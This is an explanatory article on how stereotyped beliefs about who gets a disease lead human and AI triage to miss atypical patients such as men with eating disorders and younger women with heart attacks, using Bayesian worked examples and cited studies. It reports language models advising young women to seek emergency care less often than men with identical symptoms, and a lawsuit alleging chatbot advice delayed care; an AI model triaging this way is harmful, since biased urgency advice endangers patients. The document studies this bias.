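# Stereotyped Beliefs About Disease and Missed Atypical Cases in AI Health Triage

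## How can a belief about who gets a disease make triage miss a patient?

Patients and nurses now use AI systems to judge how soon symptoms need care. This advice depends partly on beliefs about who gets which illness, so it can be wrong for people who don't resemble the usual patient, such as men with eating disorders, larger-bodied people with anorexia, women having heart attacks, and members of racial minorities. Clinicians were making these mistakes long before AI was used for triage.

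In August 2017, a 38-year-old man came to a Spanish emergency room with blood in his vomit and pain in his upper abdomen. He had lost 20 kg in 2006, during a bad time at work, and had never seen a doctor about it. A scan showed that the angle between his aorta and the artery that branches off it to supply the gut was narrow enough to squeeze the bowel between them, and his doctors took that as the diagnosis. Severe weight loss is the most common cause of such narrowing, so the narrowing did not explain why he was thin. Specialists followed him for eight months before any of them considered an eating disorder. In *Delayed Diagnosis of an Eating Disorder in a Male Patient*, Recio-Barbero, Fuertes-Soriano and colleagues (2019) attribute the delay mainly to gender bias.

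Other factors may also have delayed his diagnosis. When psychiatrists assessed him, his scores on the standard questionnaires did not point to an eating disorder, and he never reported any distress about his body. He and his family insisted on a physical cause, and he left a psychiatric ward within hours of arriving. By then his weight had dropped below 40 kg. The hospital diagnosed an unspecified feeding and eating disorder only in September 2018, after he admitted to making himself vomit and agreed to a longer stay. We can't know whether a woman with the same scan would have waited as long, and one case doesn't show how often this happens. But the suspicion that she would have been diagnosed sooner is specific enough to express as a calculation, which allows for several different ways of missing him.

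### Triage, and where AI does it

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where. The Spanish patient had plenty of medical attention, but in the wrong place. About 94% of US emergency departments use a five-level scale called the Emergency Severity Index, and the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) has the nurse work through up to four questions in order. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention right now is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, such as blood tests, scans or a specialist. Several make it level 3, one makes it level 4, and none makes it level 5. Last, the nurse checks whether heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen is abnormal enough to reconsider the level.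 Unlike the American scale, the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales also tie each level to how long the patient can wait.

Under-triage is advising less urgent care than a case needs, and over-triage is advising more. Both are common in human triage. The Emergency Nurses Association puts accuracy at 59% for assigning triage levels and at about 43% for the second question, which is meant to catch patients who look stable but are in danger. Up to 31% of patients with abdominal pain are under-triaged, as are about half of those over 80. Because human triage is fairly error-prone, a finding that an AI system misses patients is not by itself a reason to prefer a nurse.

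More AI triage probably happens in ordinary chatbot conversations than in tools labeled as triage. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Many ask about lab results or bills, but some are deciding whether to wait or go to an emergency room. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis. Its vice president for health products, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, said the latest models send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid needless escalation 99% of the time. These figures are averages from the company's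 own evaluations. If one emergency in 200 were atypical, a system could miss every atypical case and still score above 99%. A man in Florida is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his care for a clot in the lung.

Symptom checkers are the older kind of tool for the public. Users answer questions about their symptoms, and the tool suggests causes and a level of urgency, often from fixed rules or probability tables. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026), a review of 27 studies, found that these tools generally favour catching illness over avoiding false alarms, so their typical error is over-triage. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) reports that Cotte and colleagues found one AI-based checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care.

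Inside hospitals, AI mostly advises the nurse. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues, which found that nurses with such a tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and that patients moved through the department faster. Hospitals are also piloting language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text, like those behind chatbots) as triage support. These pilots prompted *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), which audited five language models for gender bias.

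### From a belief to a referral

In the MSD Manual's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, the clinician starts with the main complaint and the patient's age, sex and race. From these the clinician draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the symptoms, ideally with a probability for each. Here, a disease's prior means its probability for a patient of a given group before anyone considers the symptoms, so men and women can have different priors for the same disease. Using a patient's sex this way is ordinary medicine and not in itself a mistake.

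Symptoms then move the prior. How far they move it depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable these symptoms are in people with the disease than in people without it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

odds after the symptoms = odds before the symptoms × likelihood ratio

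A probability is still not a decision. Sending someone for care has a cost if they turn out to be well (money, a lost day, a bed someone else needed), and not sending them has a cost if they turn out to be ill. Let p be the probability of disease. Referring wastes, on average, (1 − p) times the cost of a needless referral. Not referring loses p times the cost of a missed case. The two balance at the action threshold:

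p* = cost of a needless referral / (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed case)

Triage should refer a patient whose probability of disease is above p*. The idea goes back to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which derived one threshold for ordering a test and another for treating without one. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is well. This formula is identical to the one for p* if B is instead the harm from a missed case and H the harm from a needless referral. A referral mostly leads to a closer look, so it resembles a test more than a treatment, and a low threshold makes sense for it.

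A threshold of 10% means that a missed case counts nine times as heavily as a needless referral. Ashour and El-Banna give a sense of what such a trade might look like in practice. In their scenario modelling, AI-assisted triage means 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, and 45 to 120 more needless escalations. If the low ends of those ranges go together, and the high ends too, that is three or four false alarms for each case caught, a good bargain at nine to one. (These are projections under assumed conditions, not counts of patients, and the two authors do not consider AI triage ready for routine use.)

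The weight given to each kind of error is a value judgement, and it can change. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how much the individual patient minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. Crowding can also change the weights. If staff in a full department start counting a needless referral three times as heavily, the threshold rises from 10% to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, and a patient with a 20% risk now waits, although nobody has misjudged the risk. The Emergency Nurses Association describes nurses under this kind of pressure and tells them to base the triage level on the patient's condition and ignore the number of free beds.

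### One man, four answers

This example and its numbers are invented. A triage service hears from people who are losing weight and vomiting, and 4% of the men and 12% of the women who call have an eating disorder. The difference between men and women is plausible, since *Invisible walls*, a study of stigma and help-seeking among men, gives lifetime estimates of 2.2% for men and 8.4% for women. A man calls whose symptoms have a likelihood ratio of 6, and the threshold is 10%.

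A prior of 4% is odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. That is well over the threshold, so the service should refer him. A woman with the same symptoms would have a probability of 45%.

Suppose the service treats eating disorders as ten times as common in women as in men, when they are actually three times as common. Its prior for men would then be 1.2%. Or suppose its prior is right but it gives his symptoms too little weight.

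| What the service assumes about the man | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Resulting risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 4% | 6 | 20% | Referred |
| A stereotyped prior | 1.2% | 6 | 6.8% | Missed |
| Undervalued symptoms | 4% | 2 | 7.7% | Missed |
| Both errors | 1.2% | 2 | 2.4% | Missed |

Either error alone is enough to make triage miss him. The rule multiplies the errors, so two moderate ones that each cut the odds by a factor of about three together cut them by a factor of about ten.

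Running the calculation backwards shows how strong a caller's symptoms must be to cross the threshold. A woman needs a likelihood ratio of only 0.8. Her prior already exceeds 10%, so the service refers her even if her symptoms point slightly away from the disease. A man needs 2.7, but the stereotyped prior raises this to 9.1, so he must look much more like a textbook case than a woman does to get the same advice.

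### Three routes to a missed case

**An exaggerated prior.** A stereotyped prior either exaggerates a real difference between groups or assumes one that does not exist. *Stereotypes*, by the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), models the first kind. People overestimate how common a type is in a group when that type is more frequent there than in a comparison group. The resulting belief has a "kernel of truth" but is still wrong, especially when the groups are similar. The model fits the invented service well, since women are the more frequent patients but the service's prior overstates the difference.

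A ratio of ten to one might come from the record of past diagnoses. *Delayed Diagnoses* (Schwarz, Ponder and Feller, 2009) cites a figure that men make up only about 10% of diagnosed anorexia and bulimia cases, whereas the lifetime estimates above imply fewer than four women for each man. The two figures cover different sets of disorders, so under-diagnosis probably accounts for only part of the gap. Still, a medical student or language model that learns the prior from diagnosed patients picks up the effects of earlier missed diagnoses along with the real difference between men and women.

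At the extreme, a prior can be so close to zero that no evidence will shift it, just as a prior of exactly zero stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. In Discover's *Hearts and Minds*, a doctor recalls a resident showing them a young woman's cardiogram with the rises typical of a heart attack. The doctor's reaction was "A woman my age? She couldn't be infarcting." The doctor says a 65-year-old man in that bed would have prompted an immediate call to cardiac intensive care.

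**Undervalued symptoms.** An atypical presentation is a case whose symptoms or signs differ from the textbook description of the disease. A clinician or model may treat a missing textbook feature as evidence against the disease, even though its absence means little in that group of patients. If the invented man from the earlier example doesn't worry about his body shape, someone who expects every patient with an eating disorder to do so might divide his likelihood ratio by three, from 6 to 2. That would be a mistake if men with eating disorders often lack this worry, because the ratio should compare ill men with well men, and the textbook describes mostly women.

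Recio-Barbero and colleagues think something similar happened to their patient. They cite estimates that only about 1% of anorexia research has been on males, and note that men with eating disorders more often want muscle than thinness, which the usual tests do not cover. On this view, his doctors may have treated his negative questionnaires as strong evidence when they were weak, an error that a correct prior would not have fixed.

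Even a service with an accurate prior and no other errors will miss some ill people, and it will miss more in some groups than in others. Suppose a different caller, a man, has symptoms that really do carry a likelihood ratio of 2. His risk is 7.7%, so the service advises him to stay home. A woman with the same symptoms has a risk of 21%, so the service refers her. Of 1,000 such men, 77 are ill, and the service refers none of them. The service counts a missed case as nine units of harm and a needless referral as one. By that measure this is the right policy, because missing the 77 cases does 693 units of harm and referring all 1,000 men would do 923. For 1,000 such women, referring them all does much less harm than referring none. The policy keeps total harm as low as this information allows, but every missed case among people with these symptoms is a man.

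Balsa, McGuire and Meredith (2005) distinguish this sharply from prejudice. They argue that a doctor who applies the rules of conditional probability under uncertainty is doing the best possible for each patient with the information available, even though disparities result. That seems to describe the doctor's motives correctly, but it doesn't help the 77. Better statistics can't remove the difference either. Young and Matthews cite a proof by Chouldechova that when a disease is more common in one group than in another, a score cannot, except in degenerate cases, both be calibrated in each group (its stated probabilities match observed frequencies) and have equal error rates across the groups, so someone has to choose between the two.

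One fairly easy way to avoid the miss is to ask another question. The man with a ratio of 2 needs 2.7, so a single answer that multiplies his odds by 1.4 is enough. Because further evidence can outweigh a low prior, even an accurate prior excuses less than it seems to. Schwarz and colleagues describe a man of 51 who had lost 50 pounds over five years and had seen a gastroenterologist, an endocrinologist and a haematologist. Eating disorders are rare in men of his age (in one study they cite, 2 of 42 males with anorexia had fallen ill after 30), and a doctor who knew the exact statistics might well have ranked the diagnosis low at the first visit. But tests ruled out infections, tumours and disorders of absorption, and each negative result should have raised the probability of the remaining explanations. A low prior therefore hardly explains why nobody arranged a psychiatric evaluation in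 five years.

These routes need different repairs. Balsa and McGuire (2003) traced disparities between doctors' patients to prejudice, clinical uncertainty (doctors reading minority patients' symptoms differently, or holding different priors for them) and stereotypes about health behaviour. They showed that a policy's effect depends critically on which of these is at work. In the triage example, correcting the service's statistics would help the man with the stereotyped prior but not the man whose symptoms it misreads. Hiding the caller's sex would stop the service from using any prior based on sex, true or false. To catch the man who falls just short on accurate figures, the service would need more information or a lower threshold.

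### Urgency is a sum over diagnoses

So far there has been a single disease. A real caller might have any of several, and the obvious shortcut is to find the likeliest one and give the urgency that goes with it. This is a mistake, since the likeliest explanation of most symptoms is something harmless. What matters for urgency is the total expected harm of waiting: for each dangerous disease, its probability times the harm that delay would do if the patient had it, added up over the whole list. Refer when

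p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … > (probability of none of them) × cost of a needless referral

where each p is the probability of a dangerous disease and each h the harm of delaying its treatment. With one disease on the list this reduces to the action threshold above.

After a stereotyped prior has cut his estimated risk of an eating disorder to 6.8%, the invented man might also have a 3% chance of gut cancer and a 2% chance of a bowel obstruction, with at most one of the three present. This example counts a needless referral as 1 unit of harm, a missed eating disorder or gut cancer as 9, and a missed bowel obstruction as 20. A passing stomach complaint is by far the most likely diagnosis, and none of the dangerous diseases justifies a referral alone. But the expected harm of not referring him is 0.61 + 0.27 + 0.40 = 1.28, against 0.88 for referring him, so the service should refer him. Its false belief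 about men and eating disorders remains but no longer changes the decision.

This protection has limits. If the service also undervalues his symptoms, the probability of an eating disorder drops to 2.4%, the sum falls to 0.88 and the other side rises to 0.93, so he stays home. A referral for the wrong reason may also lead to the wrong clinic, as it did in Spain.

Emergency nurses already work partly this way. The criteria for level 2 include symptoms that suggest a condition needing time-sensitive treatment, so even a stable patient qualifies if she might have an ectopic pregnancy (one growing outside the womb). Language models do not reliably do the same. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) found that three models, given the same account of headache and blurred vision, sent young women to the emergency room less often than young men, apparently because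 the models had settled on a diagnosis that doctors usually manage outside hospital. Wong recommends basing urgency on the severity of symptoms and not on the likelihood of particular diagnoses. That goes too far, because under the formula the probabilities of the dangerous diseases belong in the sum and only the ranking of diagnoses should drop out.

### Vignettes and counterfactual tests

Most of the evidence on whether AI systems make these errors comes from vignettes, short written patient cases that researchers use to test a clinician or a model. Vignettes are easy to produce, and the researcher controls every word. In a counterfactual test, the model gets the same vignette twice with only the patient's group changed, and the researcher compares the answers. Young and Matthews built 9,346 such pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department. They kept each patient's complaint,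 vital signs and medications, swapped the gender, and added matching first names because the records had none. They left 22 cases unpaired because the complaint was specific to one sex.

A difference within a pair shows that the group affected the answer, but not whether it should have. In the invented example, at a likelihood ratio of 2, a service with perfectly accurate figures refers the woman but not the man, and a counterfactual test would flag this. Wong had no clinicians' judgements for comparison, and so could not tell whether the models' referral rate for men or for women was closer to the right one.

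Identical answers can also mislead. If the vignette is a textbook case, with a likelihood ratio of 30, even the service with the stereotyped prior puts the man's risk at 27% and refers him, so the test does not detect the false belief. The belief would show up only in cases near the threshold, where the symptoms are ambiguous enough for the prior to matter.

A written vignette also differs from a real patient because it states the relevant facts in order. The man in Spain denied vomiting for months, so any account of his case from that period would have lacked the one fact that finally led to the diagnosis.

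## Which patients do clinicians miss because they do not fit the expected picture?

Written cases have no outcomes, so researchers who want to count missed patients study real ones. They usually start with people in hospital for a heart attack or stroke and look for an earlier visit at which a doctor diagnosed something else. This method finds missed diagnoses only in patients who survived and came back. The records also seldom show why the doctor was wrong, because a wrong assumption about who gets the disease, misread symptoms and a patient's late arrival can all look the same in them.

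### Heart attacks in younger women

Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues (2000), in *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department*, followed 10,689 people who came to ten US emergency departments with chest pain or other symptoms of reduced blood flow to the heart. The departments sent home 19 (2.1%) of the 889 patients who were having a heart attack, and 22 of the 966 with unstable angina, which can precede one. The odds of being mistakenly sent home were 6.7 times as high for women under 55, 2.2 times as high for patients who were not white, and 2.7 times as high for patients whose main complaint was shortness of breath. Only 41 cases were missed, so the true figure for younger women could be anywhere from 1.4 to 32.5. But the analysis adjusted for sex, main symptom and electrocardiogram together, so different symptoms probably don't explain the whole gap, and clinicians'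 prior expectations about who has heart disease may contribute.

A much larger study did not find the same excess. Of about 112,000 people admitted for heart attacks in nine US states in 2007, 993 had left an emergency department within the previous week after a visit for chest pain or a heart condition. The odds of this were almost identical for women and men. Black patients had 31% higher odds than white patients, and people under 45 had twice the odds of people aged 75 and over. However, the study groups women of all ages together and leaves out anyone whose first visit ended with a diagnosis such as stomach or lung trouble. It therefore compares men and women whose complaints already pointed to the heart, and a stereotype is least likely to affect the diagnosis in those cases.

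Hospitals can also misdiagnose heart attacks at first. *Impact of initial hospital diagnosis on mortality for acute myocardial infarction* (Wu, Gale and Hall, 2018) used the UK's national heart attack register. According to the University of Leeds' *Heart attacks in women more likely to be missed*, nearly 30% of patients had a first diagnosis that differed from the final one. Women were 59% more likely than men to get a wrong first diagnosis when the artery was fully blocked, and 41% more likely when it was partly blocked.

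*Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms* gives a hint of how this happens. Surgeons worked through a written case of a patient falling ill after an operation. When the patient was a man, 45.1% of them named heart attack as their first diagnosis; when the patient was a woman, 21.7% did. As the case supplied more clues the gap nearly closed, to 85.7% against 80.4%. These surgeons knew that women have heart attacks but needed more evidence before they thought of one, as people with a low prior would. (Differences in the symptoms of the two patients could produce the same pattern.)

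A missed heart attack may also be more dangerous for a younger woman. Vaccarino and colleagues (1999), cited in Young and Matthews' gender audit, found that women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died in hospital more than twice as often as men of the same age. The gap narrowed with age and closed by the time patients reached their mid-seventies. Medical history, severity and early treatment accounted for only about a third of the difference. All these women had been diagnosed, so the figure doesn't include missed cases. But if delay is more dangerous for younger women, their action threshold should be lower.

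Some delay happens before patients see a clinician. *Myocardial Infarction Signs and Symptoms*, a review, reports that African American women reach hospital about an hour later than patients in general, and an hour and a half later than white women. In a Chinese cohort, women arrived later than men, but the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for symptom type, so patients may misread unfamiliar symptoms just as doctors do. *Gender disparities in delayed angina diagnosis*, which uses US survey data from 2001 to 2020, reports that women's odds of having undiagnosed angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries) were 2.61 times men's. Access to care also matters, since undiagnosed people of both sexes were more often uninsured and more often from ethnic minorities.

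### Are women's heart symptoms "atypical"?

Doctors have long explained missed heart attacks in women by saying that heart attacks feel different to women. *Association of age and sex with myocardial infarction symptom presentation*, by Canto, Rogers and colleagues, is the largest study behind this view. It used a US register of 1.14 million heart attack patients from 1994 to 2006, and found that 42.0% of women and 30.7% of men came to hospital without chest pain.

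By those percentages, women's odds of having no chest pain were about 1.6 times men's. Within age groups, after adjustment for other differences, the odds ratio was only 1.30 for patients under 45 and fell to 1.03 for those 75 and over. Women tend to be older than men when they have a heart attack, and older people of both sexes more often lack chest pain, so age probably explains a good part of the overall gap.

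In *Reality Check* (2012), the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz doubted the percentages. He noted that almost 90% of patients in his group's recent studies had some kind of chest pain, as did 94% of men and 92% of women in another registry. He suspected that most of the data came from the 1990s. Another doctor in the discussion pointed out that the painless group included people who arrived in cardiac arrest or shock, and that the register did not record what the others had complained of instead.

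Later figures mostly support him, though they show a small difference between the sexes. In *Sex differences in acute coronary syndrome symptom presentation in young patients* (2013), a study of 1,015 hospital patients aged 55 or under, 19.0% of women and 13.7% of men had no chest pain. *Sex disparities in STEMI pathophysiology*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled estimate that 88.3% of younger women and 92.4% of younger men have chest pain. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), the joint standard of the main cardiology societies, describes chest pain as a similarly sensitive sign in both sexes. It adds that women more often also have nausea, breathlessness or pain between the shoulder blades, which patients and clinicians less often connect with the heart.

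Since 2021, American guidelines have told doctors to stop calling women's chest pain atypical. *Changing clinical perspectives on sex and healthcare disparities in ischaemic heart disease* explains that doctors may take the word to mean "not the heart" and treat the patient less urgently. The 2026 definition discourages both "typical" and "atypical". Another 2026 review, *Coronary Artery Disease in Women*, objects to the word for a different reason, arguing that the presentations doctors call atypical are the most common ones in women. That is hard to reconcile with almost nine out of ten women having chest pain, unless the review counts chest pain with nausea as atypical.

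In the pooled figures, 11.7% of younger women who have a heart attack have no chest pain, compared with 7.6% of younger men. If chest pain is absent equally often in women and men who are not having a heart attack, the likelihood ratio for "no chest pain" is about one and a half times as high for younger women. In triage, a lack of chest pain should then still lower the probability of a heart attack, but by less for a younger woman than for a younger man.

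Replacing the old stereotype with "women don't get chest pain" would be a mistake for men as well as women. Men made up 70% of the 2013 cohort, so roughly 100 men and 60 women in it had no chest pain. A service that looked for painless heart attacks only in women would have missed most of these cases. Old age and diabetes also make painless heart attacks more likely. *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* (2026) reports that 9.0% of patients without chest or upper abdominal pain in its hospital registry died in hospital, compared with 1.3% of those with typical chest pain, though some of that gap surely reflects how old and ill the patients without pain were.

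Outside the emergency room, clinicians can also make the opposite error and suspect disease that isn't there. *Gender-Related Differences in Chest Pain Syndromes* reports that how typical a patient's chest pain sounds no longer predicts whether the arteries are blocked. The standard methods that rely on it overestimate how often patients have blocked arteries, most of all in women.

### Strokes that look like headaches

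*Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues, 2014) linked hospital and emergency records from nine US states and examined 187,188 stroke admissions. In 12.7% of them, an emergency department had released the patient in the previous 30 days with a diagnosis other than stroke. Many of those visits may have been unrelated to the stroke, so the researchers focused on the 2,243 patients (1.2% of admissions) who had been diagnosed with harmless headache or dizziness. Unlike visits for back or abdominal pain, these visits clustered in the last few days before the stroke, which is good evidence that most were real misses.

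Women's odds of a missed stroke were a third higher than men's. The odds were 18% higher for Black patients, 29% higher for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, and 30% higher for Hispanic patients than for white patients. Age mattered much more. Doctors had probably missed 4.0% of patients under 45 but only 0.6% of those 75 and over. Symptoms may matter most. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors misdiagnosed 64% of strokes with only non-traditional symptoms, compared with 4% of those with traditional symptoms such as paralysis on one side.

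The age gap probably arises because doctors start with a low prior for stroke in young patients, which is fairly accurate because strokes are rare in the young. Newman-Toker and colleagues accept that this reasoning may be sound, but they point out that doctors have bedside rules for detecting stroke in people with headache or dizziness, and that these rules do not depend on age. Using them gives a doctor one more piece of evidence, which would also have helped the invented caller whose odds fell just short.

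Stroke symptoms differ slightly between women and men. *Sex Differences in Presentation of Stroke* (Ali, van Os and colleagues, 2021) pooled 60 studies with 582,844 patients. Symptoms such as headache and confusion, which don't point to one part of the brain, occurred in 31% of women and 27% of men. Only two of the studies adjusted for age, and none met the reviewers' standard for high quality. In *Sex-based differences in emergency department treatment times for acute ischaemic stroke*, which covers 9,167 Italian patients with suspected stroke, headache and impaired consciousness were again more common in women, and muscle weakness was more common in men. Women also have more harmless headaches and dizzy spells than men, so a headache is weaker evidence of stroke in a woman, and a doctor who correctly gives it less weight can still miss more strokes in women.

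There is some evidence that doctors rely too heavily on the expected picture of a disease. Ali and colleagues describe a cohort of people with a minor or passing stroke, in which doctors more often told women than men with similar symptoms that they had something other than a stroke. Men and women went on to have strokes at similar rates over the next 90 days, though the women's rate should have been lower if the doctors had been right.

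The sex gap doesn't appear at every step of stroke care. *Sex-based inequities in prehospital stroke identification* (Moghib and Meshref) pooled 16 studies with 1.19 million patients and found that women were 8% less likely than men to have their stroke correctly identified before reaching hospital, although dispatchers coded calls about men and women similarly. *Lack of Gender Disparities in Emergency Department Triage of Acute Stroke Patients* (Madsen, Choo and colleagues, 2014) found no gap in emergency department triage.

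The racial gap is harder to explain. There is some evidence that Hispanic patients get less thorough testing for stroke. For heart attacks, the 2026 definition reports no consistent racial differences in symptoms that would help with diagnosis, so different symptoms are not an obvious explanation there either.

### False beliefs about pain

Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked white medical students and residents whether they agreed with false statements about biology, such as that Black people have thicker skin than white people, and had them judge the pain of Black and white patients in written cases. Half of the sample endorsed such beliefs, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower and recommended less accurate treatment, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026).

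This study is the best evidence here that clinicians miss cases because they undervalue symptoms. Someone who thinks that Black patients feel less pain, or exaggerate it, will give too little weight to their reports of severe pain. This directly affects triage, because severe pain can place a patient at level 2 of the Emergency Severity Index. The study can't prove that the beliefs caused the low ratings, since people who hold them may differ from their colleagues in other ways. But its results are consistent with findings from real patients. Young and Matthews also cite Schrader and Lewis, who compared matched cases and found that African American patients received less urgent triage scores than white patients and waited longer.

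### Diseases that "belong" to someone else

In a 2004 essay, the paediatrician Richard Garcia described a Black childhood friend whose doctors treated her for one pneumonia after another until she was eight. Then a radiologist who had never met her and didn't know her race saw her chest X-ray and asked who the child with cystic fibrosis was. Cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs with thick mucus, is much more common in white people than in Black people. Her symptoms were typical of the disease, so the delay seems to have come from her doctors' assumption that a Black child was unlikely to have it. Screening at birth now catches most American cases, but many screening panels rely on gene variants found mainly in white patients, so they detect a smaller share of cases in other groups.

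Clinicians miss Lyme disease in patients with dark skin mainly because its early sign, a spreading red rash, is harder to see on dark skin and textbooks have mostly shown it on light skin. Black patients in the United States are more often diagnosed only after the infection has reached their joints or nerves. Doctors also think of Lyme as a white person's disease, partly because most recorded cases are in white people. Cases missed on dark skin don't enter the records, which helps keep them mostly white.

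Clinicians also miss "female" diseases in men for a mix of reasons. Screening policy reflects the belief that osteoporosis is unlikely in men. Men have roughly a quarter to a third of all hip fractures, but US guidance recommends routine bone scans only for women because there was too little evidence to decide about men. By contrast, doctors are right to consider breast cancer very unlikely in men, who have about 1% of cases. Men's tumours tend to be found at a later stage than women's, probably in large part because men have no routine screening and many don't know that a lump in a man's breast can be cancer.

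Women are diagnosed with depression about twice as often as men, which may partly reflect which symptoms are counted. Martin, Neighbors and Griffith (2013) reanalysed a US survey with a scale that added anger, substance abuse and risk-taking to the usual symptoms, and the gap nearly disappeared, with 30.6% of men and 33.3% of women meeting the criteria. Some of those men may have had a different problem, since heavy drinking and anger have other causes. Men are also slower to seek help for low mood, so clinicians would still see them late even with a perfect questionnaire.

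### When missed cases become the base rate

Recorded prevalence counts only diagnosed people, so missed cases in a group lower the estimated chance that its members have the disease, which leads to more missed cases. Thomas Benzoni, an emergency physician, made a similar point in the discussion of *Reality Check*, saying that doctors who test only people with classic symptoms will find the disease only in those people.

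An invented example shows how such a mistake can persist. A disease affects 10% of callers in each of two groups, A and B. Of the callers who are ill, 40% have strong symptoms, 40% moderate and 20% weak. Of those who are well, 5% have strong symptoms, 20% moderate and 75% weak. The likelihood ratios are 8 for strong symptoms, 2 for moderate and about 0.27 for weak. The action threshold is 10%. Every referral reveals whether the caller is ill, but nobody diagnoses callers who stay at home. The triage service's estimates of prevalence are 8% for group A and 4% for group B.

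| Per 1,000 callers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who are ill | 100 | 100 |
| The service's prior | 8% | 4% |
| Estimated risk with strong symptoms | 41%, referred | 25%, referred |
| Estimated risk with moderate symptoms | 15%, referred | 8%, not referred |
| Estimated risk with weak symptoms | 2%, not referred | 1%, not referred |
| Cases found | 80 | 40 |
| Recorded prevalence | 8% | 4% |

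The records match both beliefs exactly. More data of the same kind would only strengthen those beliefs, and the predictions of a language model trained on these records would match the recorded frequencies in both groups, so the model would appear well calibrated. To discover the error, the service would have to refer some callers it would not normally refer. If it referred 50 callers from group B with moderate symptoms, about nine would be ill, rather than the expected four.

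Real records capture more of the missed patients than this example does, because some come back sicker and get their diagnosis then. Some recorded differences are also true, as with breast cancer. Still, something very like the example happened with heart attacks at a hospital in Edinburgh. *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reports on 1,126 patients with suspected heart attacks there. Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The hospital used one limit for everyone, 50 nanograms per litre, and by that limit 11% of the women and 19% of the men had had a heart attack. But the top of the normal range is about twice as high in men as in women. With a more sensitive test and separate limits, 16 for women and 34 for men,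 the figures became 22% and 21%.

Although the numbers are small, the women counted as having heart attacks only under the lower limit look much more like missed patients than healthy women mislabeled as ill. Within a year, 14 of these 56 women (25%) had died or had another heart attack, compared with 24% of the women identified by the old limit and 4% of women with no heart attack by either standard.

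Not everyone accepts separate limits for men and women. In Edinburgh, part of the rise came from the better test, since a single limit of 26 for both sexes had already put the women's figure at 16%. Bima (2025), in *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I*, found that a uniform limit worked about equally well for men and women. Separate limits changed the diagnosis of only 27 patients (0.4%), and 15 of those were men who lost a diagnosis of heart attack. In a trial of 48,282 patients reported by Cardiovascular Business, the new test and separate limits raised recorded heart injury in women by 42% but did not reduce later heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths at one year. *Contemporary Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review, suggests that more accurate diagnoses do little good while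 women's tests and treatment remain unequal.

The 2026 definition still recommends separate troponin limits for men and women. It also acknowledges that there is no gold standard for diagnosing a heart attack that is independent of troponin, so researchers can't determine the right limit by checking it against true cases alone. Depending on which limit the laboratory had used, a model trained on the Edinburgh records would learn that heart attacks are either nearly twice as common in men as in women with the same suspected illness, or equally common in both.

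## Are eating disorders missed in men and in larger bodies?

Until 2013, American psychiatrists' handbook, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), required a woman to have missed three menstrual periods in a row to be diagnosed with anorexia. Men could qualify on the other criteria, but anyone who learned about the illness from that list learned to picture a woman. The fifth edition dropped the rule about periods but still requires a significantly low weight. The weight rule affects the records much as the old troponin limit did in Edinburgh, because if only thin people can be diagnosed, every recorded patient will be thin.

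In *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that men make up 10% to 25% of people with anorexia or bulimia. The range is wide, so it isn't clear exactly what an accurate prior would be. Gay men seem to be at higher risk than straight men. Researchers began to study men systematically only this century, and they still disagree about whether these disorders run a different course in men.

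In a man who wants muscle more than thinness, an eating disorder may involve a rigid high-protein diet, alternating periods of bulking up and cutting back on food, and workouts he feels unable to skip. He may weigh as much as his friends, or more. The Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire, a standard measure, covers dietary restraint and worries about eating, shape and weight. It includes a question about wanting a flat stomach but none about wanting to be bigger.

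### Anorexia without the low weight

Atypical anorexia is the DSM's name for an illness that meets all the criteria for anorexia except that the person, despite losing a lot of weight, is still within or above the normal weight range. Doctors usually distinguish the two by body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Mishra and Harrop (2023) object that the two illnesses have the same behaviours and complications, while the label can affect whether a patient reaches the right clinician and whether insurance pays.

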